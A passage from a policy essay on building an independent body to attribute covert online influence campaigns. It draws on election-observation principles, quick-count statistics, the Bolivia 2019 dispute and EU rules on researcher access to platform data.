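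Eichensehr also describes the drawbacks of leaving accusations to private companies. Accusing a government is good publicity for a security company, and the company times its accusation without regard to diplomacy. Companies' links to governments are often unclear. Several firms warned the US government before publishing, and US officials reportedly gave the firm Mandiant information that it used in its 2013 report on a Chinese army hacking unit. When a company and a government make the same accusation, readers can't tell whether they reached it independently. Eichensehr also warns of a "cyber-CSI effect", in which detailed private reports lead the public to expect more proof than governments want to reveal. Those higher expectations seem more like a benefit for an attribution body that publishes its evidence.

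Eichensehr (2020) argued that an international entity should add to the decentralised system rather than replace it. At the Internet Governance Project's workshop that year, she said that a public accusation should come with enough evidence for others to replicate or corroborate it. An attribution body should follow this advice and let rivals check its work. It should also keep states as users of its findings, because only governments can impose sanctions (Stimson Center, 2025), but give them no vote on those findings.

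### What five investigators add to one

The value of cross-checking can be put in numbers. Suppose five nodes each answer one yes-or-no question about the water accounts: did a single operator run them? Each node is right 80% of the time, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right when at least three nodes are right. There are ten ways to pick which three are right, five ways to pick four, and one way for all five, so the chance is:

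10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942

Five fairly good investigators thus give a correct majority about 94% of the time. But if they all use the same data and the same method, they make the same mistakes, and asking five is no better than asking one. The figures between these extremes are less obvious. Assume that nodes with a shared source always give the same answer as one another:

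| Arrangement of the five nodes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independent | 94% |
| Two share a source, three are independent | 90% |
| Three share a source, two are independent | 80% |
| All five share a source | 80% |

When three of a network's five nodes share a source, they always outvote the other two. The network is then as accurate as a single node, even though all five nodes sign its report.

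Organisations that attribute cyberattacks have relied on the same earlier findings more than their reports show. At the 2020 workshop Timo Steffens, who has written a book on attribution, discussed two destructive attacks of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. Investigators matched the malware to known hacking groups, then relied on earlier findings about which country each group worked for, without looking for new evidence about the country. Those findings may well be right, but ten reports made this way could all depend on one old judgement.

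A network of investigators needs the same independence as the crowds in the *Science* article, so its nodes should have different data, methods and funders. One node could work from records that the platform supplies, another from posts it collected itself, and another from company filings and a former employee's testimony. They should use different techniques to look for coordination, and they should not all depend on one donor, who could make every node cautious about the same suspect. Each node should file its written answer before seeing the others', as the RAND study and the ICT4Peace paper propose.

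This rule is in tension with the observatory's aim of standardising evidence. Participants at the 2020 workshop also suggested harmonising the methods investigators use to group related attacks. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they give every node the same blind spots. The network should therefore standardise how nodes record and describe evidence, but let each node choose its own detectors.

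The nodes in a network cannot be completely independent. They all have to get login records from the platform, and a new trick can fool all of them at once even if they have never shared a file. The 94% is therefore a best case for nodes of this quality. An honest report would list the sources and tools its nodes had in common and count nodes that depend on the same one as a single node.

### Networks that exist now

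The European Commission launched the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) in 2020. It links universities, fact-checkers and media-literacy groups through national and regional hubs, which the European University Institute in Florence coordinates. EDMO cannot compel platforms to hand over data, and it has no procedure for deciding jointly who ran an operation. Its members also do a lot of fact-checking, which an attribution body would have to avoid.

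The Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (FIMI-ISAC) is closer to the design in *Science*. Civil-society and research organisations set it up in 2023 to exchange findings in a common format, and it too relies on voluntary cooperation. It has published collective reports on elections, in which members pool the incidents they have documented and link some to known Russian operations. This is the closest any of these networks comes to joint attribution, although pooling findings is easier than having every member test the same evidence and agree on one answer. FIMI-ISAC also covers only foreign interference, so it would exclude the water vote if a local consultancy ran the accounts.

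Researchers launched the International Panel on the Information Environment in 2023. Like the UN's climate panel, it has scientists from many countries, several hundred in all, who assess published research. It does not investigate incidents or name operators.

Competing companies have jointly investigated a single attack. After the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, the analytics firm Novetta led a coalition that included Symantec, Kaspersky and Trend Micro. Davis and colleagues report that in 2016 the coalition published its methods and tied the attack to a hacking group called Lazarus, but did not accuse North Korea, although the FBI had. The competitors could agree on the technical finding and leave the state's role to others. Members of an attribution body may often reach a similar result, agreeing that one operator ran a set of accounts but not on who paid the operator.

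The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is one model for combining a single body with a network. Grindal and colleagues say its forensic work is trusted because it has its own laboratory, backed by more than twenty certified laboratories in different countries. An attribution body could likewise have a small secretariat that keeps the rules, the evidence store and the case log, while independent nodes investigate.

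### Admission, voting, dissent and expulsion

Droz and Stauffacher advise starting small, with a concrete mission, but do not specify entry requirements. Admitting applicants by test would be fairer than admitting them by reputation. Applicants could analyse old or simulated campaigns whose operators the examiners already know, and sit a new test every few years to keep their place. They should disclose their funders, clients and government contracts. Platforms, security companies and governments could supply evidence, but giving them a vote would bring in the commercial and political motives that Eichensehr and RAND describe.

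RAND's minority vote is worth copying for case selection, but findings need a stricter rule. If five independent nodes are each right 80% of the time, at least four will agree in about 74% of cases, and their shared finding will be right 99% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would leave two-thirds of cases without a finding and let one stubborn or captured node block any finding. Four out of five is a reasonable threshold, and the network should publish "inconclusive" when fewer agree. Nodes that share a source should share one vote.

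A node that disagrees should be able to publish its reasons in the same report, since later evidence may prove it right. It should also remain free to publish its own investigation under its own name, but not the network's, so that the network keeps the speed of the decentralised system. A node with a stake in the case should recuse itself. For example, if the water company funds a chair at the local university, that university's group should not vote on who ran the accounts.

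Expulsion is the most dangerous of these powers, because a majority could use it to remove a node whose findings embarrass them. The founding rules should therefore limit the grounds to fabricating evidence, hiding a funder, leaking confidential data or repeatedly failing the tests, and explicitly rule out expulsion for dissent. People from outside the network should hear the case, give the node a chance to answer, and publish their reasons. If a node is expelled for fabricating evidence or hiding a funder, the network would also have to reopen every past finding that reached the threshold only with that node's vote.

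## Borrowing rules and methods from election observation

Nobody built the bodies planned for cyberattacks, so those plans offer ideas about structure but no experience of working under pressure. Election observers have decades of that experience, in countries where each side suspects the other of cheating. They report on whether the voting and counting were sound without saying who should have won. A mission can find that officials stuffed ballot boxes without judging the winner's policies, and an attribution body could likewise report on the accounts in the water vote without judging the sale.

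### The 2005 Declaration

Established observer groups share a set of rules, the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005). The UN's Electoral Assistance Division, the Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, led the drafting. According to International IDEA's *The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*, 55 organisations endorse it. The Declaration describes observation as "process oriented, not concerned with any particular electoral result".

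Several of its rules protect impartiality. Nobody may join a mission if a political or economic interest would interfere with accurate and impartial work. A mission should not take money or practical support from the government whose election it observes, and it should disclose its funders when someone reasonably asks. The endorsing organisations also pledge to be open about their methods. Individual observers sign a code of conduct that requires them to stay neutral even in their leisure time, keep a record of where they went and what they saw, and say nothing to the press about their findings before the mission does.

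Other rules set conditions for the host government. A mission should go only if the government invites it, lets it travel and publish freely, and promises not to punish citizens who help it. The government must also give the mission access to every stage of the election process, including voting technology, without requiring a confidentiality agreement. Even then, observers should stay away if their presence would probably lend legitimacy to a clearly undemocratic vote.

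No outside body enforces the Declaration. An organisation that departs from it has to explain why in public and answer questions from the other endorsers, and each mission's own leaders decide whether an observer has broken the code. An attribution body should instead let outsiders decide whether someone has broken its code, as with decisions to expel a node.

### Long stays, short stays and local observers

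Long-term observers follow the weeks before a vote, and short-term observers arrive around polling day to watch the voting and counting. In Hungary, the OSCE's Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) had started work by 26 February 2026, more than six weeks before the election on 12 April. ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026, Interim Report* (2026) covers disputes over forged signatures on candidates' registration papers, which observers at polling stations on election day could not have seen. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) also sent a delegation and says it relied on ODIHR's long-term work. The observers presented a joint statement the day after the vote.

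An attribution body needs a similar division of labour. Investigators who started looking at the water vote on its tenth day wouldn't know how many accounts normally argue about city business, so they couldn't judge whether several thousand was unusual. A small permanent team could record ordinary activity, and extra staff could join it for a serious case. The permanent team is harder to fund than the extra staff, especially now that donors have cut observer groups' budgets.

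Citizen observers live in the country and can cover many more polling stations than a foreign mission. The Declaration tells international missions to consult credible local groups before making a statement, but to evaluate their information independently. For the water vote, a local node might notice that forty supposed neighbours all misname the same street. But the node might also include people who have already taken a side, so a node from elsewhere should check its evidence.

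### How a quick count works

Observers can check an official result without visiting every polling station. In a quick count, volunteers at a random sample of stations record the official result at each one and send it to a central office, which estimates the national result. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* (PVT stands for parallel vote tabulation) gives this formula for the margin of error:

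margin = z × s / √n

Here n is the size of the sample, s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely results are spread around their average, and z is 1.96 for a confidence level of 95%. Suppose the sample has 1,000 stations of equal size, and a candidate's share of the vote has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between stations:

1.96 × 15 / √1,000 ≈ 0.93

If the candidate averages 54% in the sample, the true share is very probably between 53.1% and 54.9%. An official announcement of 49% would then be strong evidence that someone changed the figures after the stations counted their votes, although it wouldn't show who did it. The observers can also record whether voting went properly at their stations. NDI's *Assessing an Election's Quality with a PVT/Quick Count* explains that random selection lets them generalise those findings to the whole country.

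Sampling whole polling stations can give a less precise estimate than sampling the same number of voters individually. For Peru's 2001 election, NDI calculated that it needed 163,185 voters for a margin of error of 0.32 points at 99% confidence. It divided that number by about 160 voters per station to get 1,020 stations, then took every 89th station from a randomly ordered list of 90,780. But neighbours tend to vote alike, so 160 voters at one station provide less information than 160 voters scattered across Peru. If the spread between stations were 15 points, the formula would give a margin of about 1.2 points, nearly four times the planned one. NDI acknowledges the problem and places the true margin somewhere between the two figures.

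Missing reports can do more damage. NDI says groups running their first quick count typically receive about 75% of the data within three hours, and the gaps are mostly in remote areas. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 stations don't report, and the candidate is ten points stronger there than elsewhere. The estimate will be 2.5 points too low, but the calculated margin of error will grow only to 1.07 points. NDI's remedy is to add stations to the sample, at least half of them rural.

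### Why accounts are harder to sample

A random sample needs a complete list to draw from. Election authorities have a list of polling stations, but only a platform has a list of its accounts. ODIHR's *Guidelines for Observation of Election Campaigns on Social Networks* (2021) notes that a profile can lose its popularity overnight and that observers often can't tell whether it belongs to the person it names. Platforms also delete suspicious accounts, so the missing data are probably not random, as with Peru's remote villages.

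Researchers often study only the posts that a search returns. *Monitoring of public and political discourse related to the elections on Facebook* (2026), by BROD, the European Digital Media Observatory's joint hub for Bulgaria and Romania, studied posts containing the Bulgarian word for "the elections" during the week up to the vote of 19 April 2026. Its results would therefore not include an operator who avoided the word.

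Even with a complete list, investigators could not do a quick count of fake accounts. Coordination is a relationship between accounts, so they could not detect it from one account alone, whereas a single polling station's result is meaningful by itself. A random sample of 1% of a platform's accounts would have only a one in 10,000 chance of including both members of any particular pair. It would include about 11 of the 1,100 accounts that one operator ran in the water vote, which is probably too few to reveal the network.

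Sampling works better once investigators have collected the accounts in a specific crowd. They could draw 400 of the 4,000 accounts that supported the sale at random, examine each closely and compare it with all the others. If they judged 110 to be fake, they could estimate that 27.5% of the crowd was fake, give or take about 4 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation in which accounts were drawn, not mistakes in judging individual accounts or supporters whom the original search missed.

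### Bolivia's late votes

The Organization of American States (OAS) was one of the first endorsers of the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*. In 2019 it made a statistical claim about Bolivia's presidential election, and other researchers later found the claim to be flawed.

On the night of 20 October, with about 83% of the preliminary count complete, President Evo Morales led by 7.87 points. He needed a ten-point lead to avoid a second round. The authorities then stopped publishing results for almost 24 hours, and when they resumed, his lead was 10.15 points. The OAS mission expressed surprise at a "drastic and hard-to-explain change in the trend", and its later audit described an "unexplainable surge" in the last 5% of the count. The audit's preliminary report, which raised other concerns too, appeared three weeks after the vote. Morales agreed to a new election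 the same afternoon. Hours later the heads of the military and police asked him to resign, and he left for Mexico.

Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, examined the 34,555 tally sheets and the times polling places sent them in, first asking what an honest count would have looked like. In Bolivia, randomly chosen voters count the ballots at their own voting booth. Where voters had less schooling, the counters probably did too and took slightly longer, and those areas favoured Morales. Even a small delay could change the reporting order, since a booth that reported ten minutes later could move from the 36th to the 46th percentile of reporting times. When the researchers controlled for education, region and how rural an area was, the rise in Morales's share over the evening flattened considerably.

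They also found that the surge came from mistakes in the analysis. The OAS had drawn its trend line by averaging nearby points, a method that can bend a line at its ends and create an apparent jump where two lines meet. A more suitable method removed the apparent jump. They estimated the jump at 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 7.3, so the data show no clear jump but can't exclude a modest one. A second OAS chart, based on the slower official count, had sorted times alphabetically, which put 7:01 p.m. right after 7:01 a.m. Sorting the times correctly removed the late rise.

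Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia’s 2019 election was problematic. Here’s why* defended the OAS by comparing Morales's average share before and after the 95% mark in six of the country's nine departments. Those averages would also differ if his support had risen steadily, so the comparison doesn't establish a sudden jump. Escobari and Hoover (2020), in *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, treated the pause in publication as a natural experiment, used a 2016 referendum as one of their comparisons, and reported statistically significant fraud. Rosnick (2022), who had also spotted the sorting error, tried their methods on invented results that contained no fraud, and the methods still reliably indicated fraud. A later journal article also claimed statistical evidence of fraud. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024), in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, objected that the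 groups it compared had already been converging.

Idrobo and colleagues claim only that the pattern of late votes can be explained without fraud, not that the election was clean. Their statistical argument is the stronger one. Within about a day of the vote, the OAS had called the change hard to explain, although the Declaration's code of conduct warns observers not to draw conclusions prematurely. The OAS posted the files that exposed the sorting error only after Idrobo and colleagues had circulated a draft.

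An attribution body could make the same mistake if it flagged a burst of evening posts without noticing that they followed a televised debate. Before it calls a pattern suspicious, it should write down what genuine activity would look like and test its method on crowds it knows to be real. A second node should rerun the code from the raw data before publication. Romania's annulled 2024 presidential vote showed that the consequences can be as serious online as they were in Bolivia.

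### Friendly observers and biased ones

Some governments invite election observers they can rely on to approve the result. Foreign Policy's *Vote of the Living Dead* called them "zombie monitors" in its account of Azerbaijan's 2013 election, which the president won with 85% of the vote. Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, define low-quality monitors as groups that are neither willing nor able to report fraud. They collected data on 141 monitoring organisations and found such groups at about 23% of national elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020.

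After Azerbaijan's 2020 election, voters had to sort out conflicting reports from observers. The OSCE's mission reported that laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, called the vote "competitive, open, free". Sunn Bush and colleagues found that countries with closer ties to Russia, or that belonged to regional organisations of mostly authoritarian states, were more likely to host low-quality monitors. Some democracies host them too, so their presence doesn't prove that a government is cheating.

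In *"Zombie" election monitors*, Ruthrauff (2017), a former ODIHR election adviser, doubts that calling intergovernmental organisations zombies helps and would rather challenge their lack of method. E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion* questions the sharp division between impartial OSCE observers and biased ones from elsewhere. Ruthrauff's approach suits an attribution body better than name-calling. If the water company's consultancy paid for a "Civic Integrity Institute" that declared every account genuine, the attribution body should ask the institute to disclose its data, method and funders, and should also publish its own.

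Respectable observers have biases too. Kelley (2010), in *Election Observers and Their Biases*, used case studies and a global dataset to show that politics sometimes influences assessments more than missions intend, and she warned that good intentions can undermine observers' credibility. For example, a mission might soften its report because it fears a riot. Duke Today (2012) summarised her later findings that about half the countries that hosted monitors saw some improvement, often short-lived, and that politicians cheated 25% of the time even when monitors were present. Monitoring worked best where there was already domestic pressure for change and where other countries were willing to use their influence.

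An attribution body would face similar pressures, for instance to stay quiet in the last days of a campaign or to go easier on a party its staff admire. It can guard against them by setting its evidence thresholds before it knows whom a finding will hurt.

### How observers watch campaigns online

Observers have already adapted their methods to social networks, and they too try to avoid ruling on truth. ODIHR's guidelines say that its political analyst, who covers the campaign, is not in a position to decide whether claims are true. Election Observation and Democracy Support's *EU EOM Guidelines for Observing Online Election-Related Content* (2025), written for the EU's observation missions, define information manipulation by its deceptive character "rather than its false or misleading content". In practice the EU's observers do not entirely avoid judging content, since under the same guidelines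 they also look for false claims about the electoral process and for hateful speech.

Election observers monitor online campaigns using chosen lists of accounts, pages, hashtags and keywords. *Guidelines to observe and assess online election campaigns* (2022), from the Declaration of Principles organizations, accepts that exhaustive monitoring isn't feasible and excludes messaging services such as WhatsApp for privacy reasons. ODIHR forbids its analysts to enter closed groups, even under an alias, because their presence could change how members behave and would compromise the analysts' neutrality. It also requires them to state which platforms and accounts an assessment covers, and to check samples of automatically collected material by hand.

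These methods are better at describing a campaign than at finding its operator. The OSCE's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2025) on Moldova's September election reported serious cases of foreign interference, cyber-attacks and widespread disinformation. In Hungary the following April, ODIHR observed generative AI being used to spread domestic disinformation and discredit political opponents. According to the EU guidelines, however, missions lack the capacity to monitor foreign manipulation campaigns directly and have to get information from other EU bodies.

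Specialists can go further. EDMO reports that its Hungarian hub identified hundreds of TikTok accounts, all created in March 2026, that acted together and used AI personas to attack the opposition party Tisza. One persona was an avatar of the party's leader, Péter Magyar, supposedly on truth serum. EDMO also says that networks "aligned" with the governing party, Fidesz, spread most of the AI-generated content. But an account can support a party without being run by it, so an attribution body would need more evidence before it held Fidesz responsible.

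Democracy Reporting International, a non-governmental organisation, tracked TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates during five elections in 2024 and 2025. Impersonation is one of the easier kinds of deception to establish, because investigators can ask the party which accounts belong to it.

### Which rules transfer

An attribution body can adopt most of the Declaration's rules on impartiality with little change. It should refuse money from anyone it might investigate, exclude staff with a stake in the case, and stop its members from commenting before it publishes. It should also disclose its funding sources without waiting to be asked, which is stricter than what the Declaration requires.

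Election observation missions that look at only one part of an election must say so and draw no conclusion about the whole. A report on one platform should likewise state its scope and draw no conclusion beyond that platform. Observers are also barred from certifying voting technology as acceptable. Similarly, the attribution body should never certify a crowd as genuine, because the operator may have hidden the coordination too well for the body to find.

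Election observation missions announce their presence, membership and expected length of stay, which may deter fraud at polling stations. An attribution body cannot adopt this rule unchanged, because an operator who learned of an investigation could delete the accounts involved. The body should preserve the evidence first and then add the case to its public log.

Election observers' deference to the host government does not transfer at all. The Declaration tells observers to wait for an invitation and follow lawful instructions from the authorities, which makes sense for guests at a national election. But a city council that secretly supported the water sale would never invite an investigation, and neither would the operator.

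Election observers' conditions on access are the hardest of their rules to copy. Observers can refuse to come unless a government opens its polling stations, and their absence may reduce that government's legitimacy, though less if friendlier monitors will take their place. A platform loses little when independent investigators stay away, so an attribution body can't count on bargaining for records and will often need a legal right to them.

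## Getting data from platforms

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, obliges the largest services to share data with outside researchers. It applies to roughly 25 services that the European Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok, X and, more recently, ChatGPT (as a search engine). Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on a platform, and NGOs can use it. Paragraph 4 covers data that only the company can see, but it is mostly for universities, which complicates access for a network that includes both.

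### What each kind of data can show

Public posts show what accounts wrote, when they wrote it and how they describe themselves. In the water vote, investigators could use them to compare wording and posting hours across all 4,000 accounts that backed the sale. Engagement counts show how many likes, shares or views a post received, but not who gave them. An operator can buy engagement, so a post with 900 likes may not have a large audience.

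Non-public records are more revealing. Login records contain IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, and often details of the phone or computer. If 1,100 supposed neighbours all logged in through one rented server, that would be far stronger evidence of a single operator than similar wording. It wouldn't be conclusive, because students in one hall of residence can share an address too, and a careful operator can route each account through a different household's connection. Moderation flags, the platform's internal notes that an account looks suspicious, would show whether its staff or software had already flagged the accounts. Exposure records list which users saw which posts, so they could support the findings on reach that the mandate allows.

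### Public data under Article 40(12)

Platforms must give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They may request only the data they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to civic discourse and elections. Researchers at non-profit organisations qualify, so every node in the network could apply.

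Researchers apply to the platform, which also judges their applications. The NGO AlgorithmWatch (2025) tells applicants to fill in the platform's online form, then expect to wait some weeks and answer follow-up questions. In *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 8 questions on Snap's form and 55 on Meta's, including one about the applicant's date of birth. Successful applicants often get access through an API, an interface that lets their software request data in bulk.

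The DSA40 Collaboratory, a German research project, runs an independent tracker where researchers report how their applications for platform data went. *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a July 2026 WIRED story in Ars Technica, reports that platforms had approved 20 of the 46 applications tracked and rejected 14. TikTok approved 11 of 13, while X rejected 11 of 23. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) reports that the average wait for a decision was 69 days at X, 32 at TikTok and 13 at YouTube, though the YouTube figure is based on three applications. Reporting is voluntary, and the project's coordinator, LK Seiling, thinks the true rejection rate is probably higher.

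The platforms' own figures suggest that access was getting easier on at least some of them. Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok's acceptance rate rose from 34% in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's from 33% to 61%. Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* (2025) notes that the platforms have since withdrawn from the commitment under which they published these figures, so outsiders can no longer follow the trend this way.

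### Non-public data under Article 40(4)

For non-public data, a regulator, rather than the platform, decides whether to approve an application. Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an authority that supervises the platforms established there. Most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the decisions. According to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must meet the conditions for access to public data, belong to a research organisation, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A researcher approved for a particular project becomes a "vetted researcher".

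The procedure comes partly from the DSA and partly from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

1. The lead researcher files an application on the Commission's online portal, addressed either to the coordinator at home or to the one where the platform is established. It covers every researcher on the team, describes the data, explains why the project needs it, discloses the funders, and sets out the privacy risks and how the team will control them.
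2. The coordinator where the platform is established decides within 80 working days, though it can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. If it agrees, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with the conditions of access and a delivery date.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would create serious security or confidentiality problems. The coordinator rules within another 15 days.
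5. A platform that still disagrees has 5 working days to propose mediation, which must start within 20 working days and end within 40 more. The coordinator can refuse to take part.

The regulation's examples of data researchers can request include networks of relationships between users, histories of what individual people saw, and archives of moderated accounts, but not login addresses or devices. The list is open-ended, so researchers could still ask for these, but the platform would probably object that disclosure would help others evade its security. Applicants also don't know exactly what data a platform holds. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Klinger and colleagues found few with meaningful information, citing Meta's as a bad example and the pornography site XNXX's as a good one.

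Researchers who request platform data face heavy security demands. The coordinator can insist that they work in a closed computing environment that logs each person's access and prevents unauthorised copying. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS listed further requirements in a keynote on 16 September 2026, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. They include a data management plan, an assessment of privacy risks, and compliance with the information-security standards ISO 27001 and 27002. Researchers also need a separate application for each platform, so studying a campaign that ran on four platforms would require four applications.

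Klinger and colleagues describe another catch-22, in which researchers need funding before they can apply for data, but funders want to see confirmed data access first. The regulation is less strict, since it lets applicants list a grant application that is still under evaluation. A funder may still hesitate to pay for a project with no data.

### What the rules mean for a mixed network

Weller said that only researchers at academic institutions can apply for non-public data. The DSA's preamble leaves a narrow opening for civil society organisations that conduct scientific research to support a public-interest mission, but an NGO that mainly campaigns or trains journalists would struggle to use it. The network should therefore assume that only its university nodes will get login records or moderation flags.

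Universities that obtain a platform's records can't simply share them with other nodes, because only researchers whom the regulator has vetted for the project get access. An NGO node would therefore have to accept a university's account of evidence it couldn't inspect. At least two university groups should obtain access, so that one can check the other's analysis. But if nodes that share a source also share one vote, all the universities that examine the platform's records would have only one vote between them. The remaining votes would have to come from nodes with other material, which NGOs can gather without permission to see private data.

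When a coordinator issues a reasoned request, it publishes a summary on the portal with the research topic, the platform and the data requested. An operator might read "accounts discussing the water sale" there and learn of the investigation. As with its own public log, the body should save the evidence before the summary appears, and it should describe its topic as broadly as the regulator will accept.

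Attribution also may not count as the kind of research the law covers. Two researchers with first-hand experience of the procedure have asked whether DSA access suits "forensic investigations that might resemble contract research more than academic research". A project on how covert accounts affect local votes in the EU would be easier to justify than a request to find out who ran one campaign. For the same reason, a regulator may be reluctant to let the team publish a list of named accounts.

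### The first applications

Those two researchers, Goanta and Iamnitchi, describe their rejected request in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how influencer marketing and paid livestreams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API failed to deliver, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened.

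The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The researchers had not proved their status, because they had submitted documents that weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They also gave too little information about their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, the need for the data and time frames, and what they could publish without exposing personal data.

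Two of the applicants already had experience with this procedure from a European Research Council pilot. The applicants concluded that an application is a legal submission from an institution, so it needs lawyers, security officers and data protection staff from the beginning. They also admit that applying before the regulators published their guidance was a mistake. Some of the five failures look fixable, especially the language of the documents, so the case shows that the procedure is demanding but not that it can't work.

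Nobody else seems to have done better. The regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said in mid-September that the regulators had approved none, and no approval appears to have become public by early December.

Even an approval would have come too late for most elections. Suppose a team had applied on the same day as Goanta and Iamnitchi to study Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, and the regulator had said yes on 19 February. If the platform then used every step open to it, and each step took its full time, the calendar would look like this (ignoring public holidays):

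| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Application | 28 October 2025 |
| Regulator approves | 19 February 2026 |
| Platform asks for changes | 6 March |
| Regulator rules on the changes | 21 March |
| Platform proposes mediation | 27 March |
| **Hungary votes** | **12 April** |
| Mediation starts | 24 April |
| Mediation ends | 19 June |

The team might wait until almost ten weeks after the vote. In the water case, the campaign lasted ten days, but the first decision alone would take about sixteen weeks. An attribution body could apply in advance for a long-running project on local votes, but it would have to persuade the regulator that it needs data on disputes that haven't happened yet. More realistically, it would publish a first finding based on public data and later use non-public records to confirm or correct it.

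### The fine on X

The clearest example of the EU enforcing access to public data is its case against X. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The other two breaches concerned its blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. In January, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released an imperfectly redacted copy of the decision as evidence of EU censorship.

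Marsh and Seiling (2026) reviewed the leaked text in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. Later it mentioned only three employees who worked on them, all part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Meanwhile, it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, which makes it hard to argue that the data was too sensitive for researchers.

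The Commission took a position on most of the points that researchers had been arguing about with platforms:

- **Fees.** Charging researchers for public data unlawfully restricts access to it, particularly when the platform offers no free alternative.
- **Affiliation.** A platform can't reject applicants for public data solely because they lack an institution.
- **Location.** Researchers can be anywhere in the world, as long as their work helps to explain risks in the EU.
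- **Scraping.** A platform's terms can't forbid eligible researchers to collect public data with their own software.
- **Subject.** Research may examine how people misuse a platform as well as how the company designed it.

The last point matters most for an attribution body. X had argued that a study of information operations would be about bad actors and not about X itself, which would have excluded nearly all of the body's work. X appealed on 20 February 2026, so the EU courts may still narrow the Commission's reading of the law.

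In July the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems. X promised free access, faster decisions, "appropriate volumes of data", and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. It has until mid-January 2027 to deliver, and an independent auditor will check the result. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that the European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators sit, had called the plan "overall inadequate to address the infringement". They also point out that X could still block scrapers by technical means after dropping the contractual ban.

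Cases against other companies have not gone as far. On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (DW, *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations*, 2025). A preliminary finding carries no fine, and the companies can respond before the Commission decides. AliExpress avoided a finding on data access by making binding commitments in June 2025.

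### Democracy Reporting International against X

Researchers can also go to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, the NGO that tracked impersonation on TikTok, first applied to X in April 2024 for data on the German federal election. X refused in November, and the NGO sued in February 2025. It lost because German courts grant emergency orders only to applicants who act quickly, usually within a month or two.

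It prepared better for the next case, setting X strict deadlines when it applied for data on the Hungarian election and suing as soon as X refused. The Berlin regional court decided that it had no jurisdiction and that the researchers should have sued in Ireland. The higher regional court disagreed and on 17 February 2026, 54 days before the vote, ordered X to provide access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June. Two days later, the Irish regulator turned down Goanta and Iamnitchi.

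Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the winning NGO and the legal group that supported it, describe the ruling in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The court treated access to public data as a right that researchers hold themselves and can enforce where they work. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that an "activist organization" doesn't qualify. It also readily accepted that looking for coordinated inauthentic behaviour during an election, which is close to what an attribution body does, is research on a systemic risk.

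The ruling doesn't bind other courts, in Germany or elsewhere, and suing again for every election is an expensive way to get data. An attribution body should still copy the method by applying early, setting deadlines in writing, and having a lawyer ready before the platform refuses.

### What the research interfaces leave out

Access through an official interface doesn't guarantee complete data. Bekavac and Palmieri tested this during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok, recorded all the posts and accompanying data the platforms sent, and then requested the same material through Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces.

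Meta excludes accounts with too few followers, and that rule alone removed 49% of the posts that the Instagram accounts had seen. This gap is serious for an attribution body because many of the supposed residents in the water vote would probably have few followers. Posts can also take up to four days to reach the interfaces, so stories and livestreams that vanish within 24 hours never appear there. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate for political posts was about twice as high. An investigator who starts a month late may miss the posts that led TikTok to act.

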